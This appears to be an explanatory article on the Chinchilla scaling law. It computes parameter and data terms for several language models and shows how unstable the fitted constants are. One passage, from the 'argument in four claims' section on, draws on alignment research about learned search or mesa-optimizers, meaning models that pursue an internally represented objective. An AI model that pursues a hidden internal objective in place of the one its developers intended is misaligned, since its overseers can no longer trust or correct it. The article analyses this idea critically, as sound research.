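# What the parameter term of a fitted scaling law says about whether a language model is short of capacity

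## The loss formula and the argument built on it

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the best-known scaling law predicts a number called the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Engineers use this law to plan training runs. Some readers also take one of its terms as a sign that a model is short of capacity, and draw conclusions from that about the kind of algorithm the model has learned.

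### What the formula predicts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. WebText2, a dataset that OpenAI collected for early scaling experiments, contains 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, and large models have billions of them.

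The cross-entropy loss scores these predictions. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. These losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, so a loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true next tokens is about 13.5%. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. No model can reach zero, because even an ideal reader could not fully predict text.

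The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and its symbols stand for the following:

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training, in nats per token.
- N is the model's size, counted in parameters.
- D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the floor that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A sets the size of the parameter term, A/N^α.
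- α, the parameter exponent, sets how fast the parameter term falls as N grows.
- B sets the size of the data term, B/D^β.
- β sets how fast the data term falls as D grows.

The parameter term and the data term together make up the reducible loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues proposed this form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and explained each term by comparing three predictors. The first is an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution of text. Its loss is the entropy of text, which E should match. The second is the best possible transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with N parameters, which unlimited training on unlimited data would find. The parameter term stands for how much worse this transformer does than the ideal predictor because it has only N parameters. The third is the model that a real training run produces after one pass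 over D tokens. The data term stands for the difference in loss between this model and the best transformer of its size.

So far this is true by definition, since the loss of the real model always equals the ideal loss plus those two gaps. The formula adds the assumptions that each gap follows a power law and that the last gap depends only on D, even though the trained model also has N parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues made the second assumption on the ground that the theoretical convergence rate of their training method does not depend on the number of parameters. Earlier results for two-layer networks pointed to a parameter exponent of 1/2, and convergence theory allowed a data exponent of at most 1/2. Their fit gave 0.34 for the parameter exponent and 0.28 for the data exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reported a refit with exponents of about 0.35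 and 0.37.

### Where the formula came from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced a predecessor of the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, the loss fell as a power law in N with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the whole loss by 0.95. The law has no constant term, so the predicted loss approaches zero as N grows. They knew the loss must eventually level off, because the entropy of language is not zero, but they saw no sign of this in the range they covered. They then combined the effects of parameters and data in a single equation, chosen partly on the principle that even with unlimited data "a model with fixed size will be capacity-limited". They called the equation's good fit the most important justification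 for it.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and wrote the version with the floor E. The blog post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* plots the two laws together. They stay close over a range of training compute and then diverge, because Kaplan's curve approaches zero while Hoffmann's levels off at E. Their agreement within the tested range is therefore weak evidence of how loss behaves far outside it.

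Both groups wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so increasing one means reducing the other. The compute-optimal choice is the split with the lowest predicted loss. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a little over three times. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement largely to Kaplan's experiments, which used one learning-rate schedule for every run, understating how well a model could do on less data, and included many models with fewer than 100 million parameters. To test their own advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute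 as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Nobody has derived the formula from first principles. Its five constants are the values that best matched the final losses of a particular set of runs, on particular text, with a particular training recipe. Researchers are still proposing explanations for why the formula's shape works. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a theory in which both exponents equal 1/3, which leaves A and B to be explained, while rival accounts trace the power laws to power laws in the data. The form of the formula is not settled either. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, the loss from fitting accidents of the training data. This term grows with the number of parameters when data is short.

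### The argument in four claims

Suppose that someone works out the parameter term for a particular model and finds it sizeable. The argument under examination then goes like this:

1. More parameters would lower this model's loss.
2. Parameters are therefore scarce for it.
3. Scarcity favours short general procedures over stored cases.
4. The short procedure may be a search.

The scaling literature already describes the parameter term as a matter of capacity. *Practical Scaling Laws* labels A/N^α "the capacity term", reasoning that it alone remains when data and training time grow without limit. There is also some experimental evidence that models short of capacity favor general procedures. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that small transformers that could not memorize their training data learned rules that extrapolated in arithmetic tasks, while larger ones relied on memorized pairs of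 inputs and outputs. Arithmetic is an easy test, though, because a short rule certainly exists. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) varied the size of the dataset and found that models memorized until their capacity filled, after which memorization fell and generalization began.

The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) suggests a different cause for general structure in models, in a passage marked as speculative. Large datasets present the same concept hundreds of times in slightly different words, and fitting what the versions share takes fewer parameters than fitting each one separately. On this account, variety and repetition in the data push models towards general structure. This would affect a large model trained on varied text as well as a small one, so finding general procedures in a model would not by itself show that it was short of parameters.

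The step to search comes from the alignment literature, which studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. It relies on a distinction between two learned ways of producing good outputs. A lookup policy recalls stored responses to cases, and its purest form is a table with a separate entry for every input. A search policy generates options internally and selects among them by some criterion, as a chess program does when it tries out lines of play and keeps the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained model that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer if it scores the options against an objective represented inside the model. The paper argues that a search can be a compressed substitute for a long list of answers, because a general method for solving any maze may take less space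 to write down than every turn of one very long maze.

The fitted formula bears directly only on the claim that more parameters would lower the loss. Because loss is a function of the probabilities a model outputs, two models with the same size, training tokens and output probabilities have the same loss, even if one recalls its answers and the other searches for them. No collection of (N, D, L) measurements can distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

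The formula's prediction that more parameters would help a model doesn't show that the model is short of them, because it makes the same prediction for every model. With A and α positive, the slope of the loss in N is −αA/N^(α+1), which is negative at every finite size, even at trillions of parameters. If a nonzero parameter term proved a shortage, every language model would be short of parameters. That would include a model of the ideal size for its budget, because at the compute-optimal split the two shrinking terms balance each other and neither is zero. The size of the expected gain could distinguish one model from another.

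The slope is also negative partly because of the formula's shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that on a small fixed dataset, the loss stopped improving as N grew and the models began to overfit. The Chinchilla formula cannot produce that pattern with any positive constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that never went through their data more than once. The prediction that more parameters will help is best supported for runs of that kind.

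### Capacity-bound models and capacity pressure

The argument uses the word "scarce" in two senses. A model is capacity-bound if adding parameters, with nothing else changed, would lower its loss appreciably, which scaling experiments can estimate. Capacity pressure is the advantage that training gives to doing the same job with fewer parameters, and it concerns which of several possible solutions training will favour in the model at hand.

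A person whose bookshelf is full would benefit from another shelf, and in that sense she is short of space. She might replace her books with one-page summaries she writes, but she is much more likely to stop buying books or get rid of those she never opens, which leaves the remaining books at their full length.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a language model to a telescope, with parameters as the aperture and training data as the exposure time. Training picks up the most common patterns first, then rarer and more intricate ones, until the model runs out of capacity, the learning signal becomes too noisy, or new data runs out. If capacity runs out first, the simplest outcome is that the model never learns the rarest patterns. It predicts some obscure names and facts badly, and its loss is a little higher than a larger model's, but it has not replaced its stored cases with an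 algorithm.

A model can also be under capacity pressure without being short of capacity. Training recipes often include regularization, a penalty on the parameters that pushes towards simpler solutions. Hubinger and colleagues list it, alongside the limited size of the model, as a source of bias towards compact policies. A model with far more parameters than it needs would still be subject to that penalty.

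If a model handles many cases with one compact procedure, the parameters this frees can go towards patterns it had been missing, and the loss falls. The argument depends on this link between compact procedures and lower loss. Hubinger and colleagues have it in mind when they write that a base optimizer (the training algorithm) will try to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from a given capacity. The strength of the effect depends on how much loss the freed parameters would save elsewhere, and on whether a compact procedure exists for the cases in question and training can find it. The parameter term helps estimate the saving, but it doesn't show whether such a procedure exists, because the term would be positive whether the model had condensed its cases or dropped the rare ones.

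## Calculating the parameter term for a given model

How much adding parameters would reduce the loss depends on the size of the parameter term. Calculating this term requires the model's parameter count and two fitted constants, A and α. Comparing it with the data term also requires the number of training tokens and the constants B and β.

### Chinchilla with three sets of constants

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The easiest way to raise N to the power α is to take its natural logarithm, multiply by α, and exponentiate:

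1. ln N = ln(7 × 10^10) = 24.9718
2. α × ln N = 0.34 × 24.9718 = 8.4904
3. N^α = e^8.4904 = 4,868
4. A/N^α = 406.4/4,868 = 0.083 nats

The data term takes the same steps:

1. ln D = ln(1.4 × 10^12) = 27.9675
2. β × ln D = 0.28 × 27.9675 = 7.8309
3. D^β = e^7.8309 = 2,517
4. B/D^β = 410.7/2,517 = 0.163 nats

Together the two terms come to about 0.25 nats, and the parameter term is 34% of that. Soon after the paper came out, a commenter on an internet forum made the same calculation and concluded that making the model bigger without training it for longer would address only about a third of the remaining reducible loss. As the commenter also cautioned, the constants were tuned on a limited range of runs, and the formula may fail when one variable goes to infinity.

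The commenter also did the calculation for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using the older law from Kaplan and colleagues. That law adds a number for parameters (77.7 for GPT-3) to a number for data (60) and raises the total to the power 0.103, which gives a loss of 1.66. With unlimited data the loss would be 1.57, and with unlimited parameters it would be 1.52. Because the sum is raised to a power, the loss doesn't divide into a part due to parameters and a part due to data. Only laws in which the two effects add directly to the loss, such as the Chinchilla formula, have a parameter term.

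The one-third figure depends on the constants used. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values, including α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, in comments that Hoffmann's team had left in the source file of their paper. They also refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from one of that paper's figures. Their constants differ from the original ones because the original fitting program stopped too early. The table gives Chinchilla's terms under each set.

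| | Hoffmann, rounded | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| N^α | 4,868 | 4,772 | 5,915 |
| D^β | 2,517 | 2,887 | 27,737 |
| Parameter term (nats) | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term (nats) | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Parameter share of reducible loss | 34% | 37% | 52% |
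| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The parameter term barely changes across the three columns, but the data term falls by more than half, which raises the parameter share from a third to a half. Part of that fall comes from rounding. Because β multiplies a logarithm of about 28, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term 15% larger. Anyone repeating the calculation should keep four decimal places in the exponents.

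Besiroglu and colleagues list several works that relied on the older constants, including a study of the carbon emissions from training, the design of a small language model called TeenyTinyLlama, and a popular blog post by nostalgebraist on whether developers were running out of text. At Chinchilla's scale, calculations that use the older constants have a data term about twice as large as the refit gives. The rest of this section uses the refit because it matches the reconstructed runs better.

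### The term, its shares and the gain from doubling

People report the size of the parameter term in several ways, and the numbers for one model can differ by a factor of ten or more. The values for Chinchilla under the refit are as follows.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | A/N^α | 0.081 nats |
| Share of reducible loss | parameter term ÷ (parameter term + data term) | 52% |
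| Share of total loss | parameter term ÷ predicted loss | 4% |
| Gain from doubling N | parameter term × (1 − 2^−α) | 0.0175 nats |

The parameter term is the loss that would disappear if the model had unlimited parameters and its data term stayed the same. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 nats corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of 13.9% for the true next token, which would rise to 15.1% without the parameter term. A finite model can get only part of that improvement, and in the formula the term shrinks slowly as parameters are added. Halving the term takes 2^(1/α), or about 7.3, times as many parameters, which would take Chinchilla from 70 billion to over 500 billion.

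The parameter term is 52% of Chinchilla's reducible loss but only 4% of its total loss, because most of the total is the floor E. The 52% could easily lead a reader to think the model is badly short of capacity. The 4% depends on E, and therefore on how predictable the text is and how the model's developers split it into tokens.

Whether a model is capacity-bound depends on how much its loss would fall if its parameters were doubled. With α at 0.3478, doubling N removes 21% of the parameter term, whatever the size of the model. For Chinchilla, that is 0.0175 nats, under 1% of its total loss, and it would raise the geometric-mean probability the model assigns to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.1%. Doubling the training tokens instead would reduce the loss by 0.0168 nats. Either change would double the training compute.

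It's hard to say whether 0.0175 nats is an appreciable gain, but comparing Chinchilla with Gopher helps a little. The refit's constants predict a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, which is 0.026 above Chinchilla's, and Gopher scored 7.6 percentage points lower on MMLU. So a few hundredths of a nat can accompany a visible difference in ability. But the two models also differed in their training algorithm and mix of text, and the measured gap in loss was larger. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher, a gap of 0.079 nats, or three times the predicted one. They cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

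### What a compute-optimal split does to the share

Chinchilla's parameter share is close to a half for a reason that has little to do with Chinchilla. Because training compute is about C = 6ND, a fixed budget C allows D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first of the two shrinking terms falls, and the second rises because a larger model leaves less of the budget for tokens. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

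−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N, and then writing 1/D for 6N/C, gives the compute-optimal condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Raising N by 1% and raising D by 1% each add 1% to training compute. The first lowers the parameter term by about α percent, and the second lowers the data term by about β percent. If one change reduced the loss more than the other, the developer could reach a lower loss with the same compute by shifting some of it to that variable, so at the best split the two reductions are equal.

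The condition fixes the parameter share. It makes the data term α/β times the parameter term, so the parameter term's share of the two together is

1/(1 + α/β) = β/(α + β)

For a compute-optimal model of any size, the parameter term's share of the reducible loss depends only on the two exponents, not on N, D, C, A or B. Under the refit, the share is 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658), or 51%. With Hoffmann's unrounded exponents it is 46%. The theory in *Neural Scaling Universality* sets both exponents at 1/3, which makes the share exactly one half.

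The parameter share is a poor measure of how much of its capacity a model has used. By the refit, a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters should train on about 23 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters on about 16 trillion. The parameter terms of these two hypothetical models are 0.357 and 0.032 nats, so the smaller model's is eleven times as large, but both models have a parameter share of 51%. A developer who followed the compute-optimal rule exactly would get the same share at every scale.

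The condition also shows whether a model is too small or too large for its budget. A model whose share is above β/(α + β) has fewer parameters than the compute-optimal model for the same budget, and one whose share is below it has more. Chinchilla's 52% under the refit is almost exactly at the optimum, which for its budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Under Hoffmann's unrounded constants, its 37% is well below the optimum of 46%, so Chinchilla would be too big, and the best model would have about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. This agrees with the paper, whose parametric fit projected 40 billion parameters for Gopher's similar budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates of the optimum fell between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the top of that range, citing data and computing efficiency.

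With the refit's constants, the 41-billion-parameter model has a predicted loss only about 0.003 nats above Chinchilla's for the same training compute, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. But its parameter share is 61%, compared with Chinchilla's 52%. Two models with the same training compute and nearly the same loss can therefore have quite different parameter shares, depending on how their developers divided the compute between parameters and tokens.

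Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the formula in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter. The exponent on compute is then the same for every M, and M only sets the height of the curve. The parameter share becomes A/(A + B/M^α), which depends on no property of the model except M. The refit's exponents are nearly equal, so the same holds approximately. At 20 tokens per parameter, the share is 50% for a model of 1 billion parameters and 53% for one of 1 trillion. A model's parameter share therefore adds little information beyond its tokens per parameter.

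The optimal ratio varies between fits. Besiroglu and colleagues got around 20 tokens per parameter from their refit, and about 70 from Hoffmann's published constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked whether the answer depends on how parameters are counted. The sizes Hoffmann's team listed for their 50 model designs differ by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives, but refitting the law with three different counts gave about 20 each time. A 15% error in N also changes the parameter term by only about 5%, so miscounting on this scale matters little. The training recipe matters more, and *Neural Scaling Universality* estimates an optimum of 60 ± 38 tokens per parameter from Pythia, a family of openly released models.

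### GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B

GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, lie on opposite sides of the optimum. Hoffmann's team lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The token count for Llama 3 8B has to be inferred. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists the 70-billion-parameter version at 15 trillion tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter version saw the same amount of text, it trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the figure of roughly 1,900 that the software company Druva gives on its blog. If the true count were half as large, the model's parameter share would be 81% instead of 85%.

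For GPT-3, ln N is 25.8881. Multiplying by 0.3478 and exponentiating gives N^α = 8,134, so the parameter term is 482.01/8,134 = 0.059 nats. Its ln D is 26.4270, which gives D^β = 15,788 and a data term of 0.132. For Llama 3 8B, ln N is 22.8027 and N^α is 2,782, so the parameter term is 0.173. Its ln D is 30.3391 and D^β is 66,041, so the data term is 0.032. The table also includes Gopher and the larger Llama 3 for comparison.

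| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Parameter share | Gain from doubling N | Gain from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280B | 0.3T | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 28% | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.3T | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 31% | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 52% | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 15T | 214 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 72% | 0.017 | 0.007 |
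| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 85% | 0.037 | 0.007 |

Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B have the same parameter term. The formula makes it a function of N alone, so every model with 70 billion parameters gets 0.081, regardless of how much text it was trained on or what it learned. The term's share is higher for Llama 3 70B because ten times as much text has shrunk its data term, which is a poor reason to think that model is shorter of capacity than Chinchilla.

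A badly planned model can have a small parameter term. Gopher has a smaller parameter term than Chinchilla but a higher predicted loss, because its developers used too much of the compute budget on parameters.

The predictions for GPT-3 and Llama 3 shouldn't be compared with the losses that OpenAI and Meta measured, because the constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer and the formula doesn't account for data quality. The table does allow a rough comparison of gains. Llama 3 8B would gain the most from more parameters, so if any of the five models can be called capacity-bound, it is this one. Doubling its parameters would lower its loss by 0.037 nats, five times the reduction from doubling its training text.

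Developers train models far past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, to get a small model that is cheap to run, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The 20-to-1 rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of answering users afterwards. A model that will answer billions of queries may well be worth overtraining, and its high parameter share then reflects a decision about running costs.

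### How far outside the fitted range these numbers lie

The figure for Llama 3 8B also depends on the weakest part of the calculation, which is extrapolating beyond the runs used to fit the law. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the ratios in Hoffmann's runs, which span 0.0361 to 341 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B's ratio is five and a half times the highest of these, and its 15 trillion training tokens are about thirty times as many as in Hoffmann's longest run. Its size is within the fitted range, which ended at about 16 billion parameters. GPT-3's ratio and token count are within the range, but it is eleven times the size of the largest model in the fit. Even Chinchilla is more than four times that size.

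The formula can break down when the ratio of tokens to parameters is extreme, at least when there is far too little text for the model's size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. They could not explain why, and these were the only runs that the formula described badly.

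The evidence is more encouraging at the top of the range. Gadre and colleagues fitted their version of the law to a handful of small runs with 11 million to 411 million parameters, one at 320 tokens per parameter and the rest at 20. They then used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used in the fit. They report that the prediction was accurate. This supports the general shape of the formula at high ratios, but not Besiroglu's constants, because Gadre's team fitted their own constants to different text and tested only up to twice the highest ratio in their fit.

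Constants fitted to runs with a similar ratio of tokens to parameters would give a more reliable parameter term for a model like Llama 3 8B. Kricheli and colleagues mention such runs in an experiment by Sardana and colleagues, which went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and in a set of published models compiled by Choshen and colleagues, which reaches 4,284.

### Where models released in 2025 and 2026 fall

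Llama 3 8B's ratio of training data to parameters was unusual in 2024 but has become less so. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, in an August 2025 summary, that the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter.

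The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The active parameters are the ones a given token uses, and they can be a few percent of the total. In a dense model, the kind Hoffmann's team trained for their fit, every token uses all the parameters. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 15.5 training tokens per total parameter and 484 per active parameter. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a dense model released the same month, has 437.5 per parameter.

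Epoch AI's list ends in that month. A personal webpage, *synthetic pretraining tracker*, collects developers' own statements about their open-weight models up to February 2026. The next table takes the tokens per parameter from that page and applies the refit to calculate parameter shares, once with N as the total parameter count and once with N as the active count.

| Model | Released | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Share with total N | Share with active N |
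|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (dense) | March 2025 | 519 | 519 | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 32B (dense) | May 2025 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 82% | 82% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15 | 484 | 51% | 77% |
| OLMo 3 32B (dense) | November 2025 | 188 | 188 | 71% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 29 | 953 | 57% | 81% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 38 | 713 | 59% | 80% |

Most dense models of this period were trained on more than 341 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in Hoffmann's runs, and small models can be far above it. The tracker lists Qwen 3 0.6B, which Alibaba trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger Qwen 3 models, at 60,000. The refit gives it a parameter share of 95%, but this estimate is of little use because the ratio is 176 times the top of the fitted range.

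For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter term depends on which parameter count goes into the formula. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones. With the total, its parameter term is 0.032 nats, a share of 51%, and the model looks compute-optimal. With the active count, the term is 0.107 nats, more than three times as large, and the model looks heavily overtrained. Neither choice is clearly right. The compute needed for training depends mainly on the active parameters, while what the model can store presumably depends on all of them. The formula has only one N, and Hoffmann's team fitted it to dense models, where the two counts are the same. Any single parameter term reported for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore come with the count used to calculate it.

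Token counts have also become harder to interpret. Some developers report the size of the dataset and others the number of tokens the model processed, and the two differ when training repeats text. Hoffmann's team reports that even Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens included 1.24 passes over the web data and 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, so nearly a tenth were repeats. Counting only fresh tokens would raise Chinchilla's data term from 0.075 to about 0.078. The two counts differ more for OLMo 2 32B, which Allen AI trained for one and a half passes over its data. Kimi K2.5's total includes about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text that Moonshot added to the earlier model's training. Arcee generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large's 17-trillion-token run.

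The parameter term depends only on N, so these uncertainties about tokens don't affect it. They do affect the data term and therefore the share. Some token counts aren't public. The tracker marks the count for Mistral Large 2 as undisclosed, while Epoch AI's table gives 29 trillion without citing a statement by the developer.

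## Checking whether the fit can separate parameters from data

Every parameter term in the tables above depends on A and α. A formula can predict the total loss accurately and still get the parameter term wrong, and the argument about capacity depends on the size of that term. A constant is identifiable if the training runs determine its value separately from the others. Whether A and α are identifiable depends on which models the researchers trained and how they did the fitting.

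### The Epoch AI replication

Besiroglu and colleagues, the Epoch AI team whose refit supplied most of the numbers so far, did not have DeepMind's data, so they extracted it from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. Each dot is a training run, and they read the model's size and training compute from the dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01 nats. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they lined the dots up with the text labels. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs that Hoffmann's team had reported, and fitted 240 after leaving out the five with very little training text for their model size.

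The original constants matched these runs badly, mostly because Hoffmann's team had rounded the values they published. The published constants had a log-likelihood of 562, where higher means a better match, compared with 838 for the unrounded constants and 880 for the refit. The rest of the mismatch arose because the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped too early. It did so because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed.

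The early stop also explains some suspiciously precise results. Hoffmann's team reported that β/(α + β), the parameter share at the compute-optimal split, lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula to random subsets of the data, but the program stopped early each time, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values.

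Besiroglu's team estimated uncertainty in a similar way, with a program that ran to completion. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The standard error of a constant measures how much it varied between refits.

| Constant | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 | yes |
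| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 | no |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 | no |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 | no |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 | yes |

E and β changed by much more than chance would explain, while A and α did not. B grew fivefold, but the change isn't statistically significant because B's standard error is 62% of its value.

B is the data term for a model trained on a single token, since 1 raised to any power is 1. It is so uncertain because the shortest run in Hoffmann's study used 5 billion tokens, so estimating B means extending a curve back over more than nine orders of magnitude. If the data term at 50 billion tokens stays fixed and β changes by one standard error, B changes by a factor of 1.6. Likewise, A is the parameter term for a model with one parameter. Neither number means much without its exponent, so A values from different studies aren't directly comparable.

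When α rises, the best-fitting A rises too, so the parameter term stays about the same for the models in the data. Holding A at 482.01 while moving α up and down by its standard error ignores this, and gives Chinchilla a parameter term from 0.049 to 0.134 nats, a range too wide to be of much use. It makes more sense to fix the term at a model size in the middle of the data, such as 1 billion parameters, where the refit gives 0.357 nats. Moving α by one standard error then gives Chinchilla a term between 0.075 and 0.089 nats. This range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.357 and the risk of extrapolating to a model four times larger than any in the fit.

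### How the floor trades against the other terms

Besiroglu's team refitted the formula after restoring the five excluded runs. A and α barely changed, to 463.3 and 0.345, but β rose to 0.452, E rose to 1.89, and B became 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. The next table shows the results of applying all three sets of constants to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, which is near the middle of Hoffmann's range on a logarithmic scale.

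| | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit to 240 runs | Refit to all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.890 |
| Parameter term | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Data term | 0.368 | 0.254 | 0.183 |
| Predicted loss | 2.421 | 2.429 | 2.437 |
| Parameter share of reducible loss | 49% | 58% | 67% |

The predicted losses are within 0.016 nats of each other, little more than the error in reading a loss off the plot. But the floor differs by 0.2 nats, and the data term halves from one fit to the other. Over the range of the data, a faster-falling data term with a higher floor produces nearly the same curve as a slower-falling one with a lower floor.

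The parameter term stays at about 0.36 throughout. Chinchilla's parameter term is also stable. With all 245 runs it is 0.084 nats, close to its value under the other two sets of constants. But its parameter share rises from 52% to 67% when the five unexplained runs are restored. For this dataset, at least, the size of the parameter term is much more reliable than its share.

The estimated parameter exponent can also depend on whether the fit includes a constant floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a power law in parameter count N to the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger.

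The slope of the loss shows why. On a logarithmic plot, the slope of L against N is

d ln L / d ln N = −α × (parameter term / L)

A fit with no floor treats this slope as the exponent. If the parameter term is only a sixth of the total loss, the apparent exponent is a sixth of α. With the refit's constants and 300 billion training tokens, the slope is about 0.10 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.05 for one with 1 billion, although α is 0.35 for both. Kaplan's team fitted a law without a floor and found an exponent of 0.076, which lies between these two values. The missing floor would be enough to produce an exponent that low, but this doesn't prove that it did, because Kaplan's team used different text and counted parameters differently.

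In a fit like the Pythia one, where every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, the fitted floor is the irreducible loss E plus the data term at that token count, because nothing in the runs separates the two.

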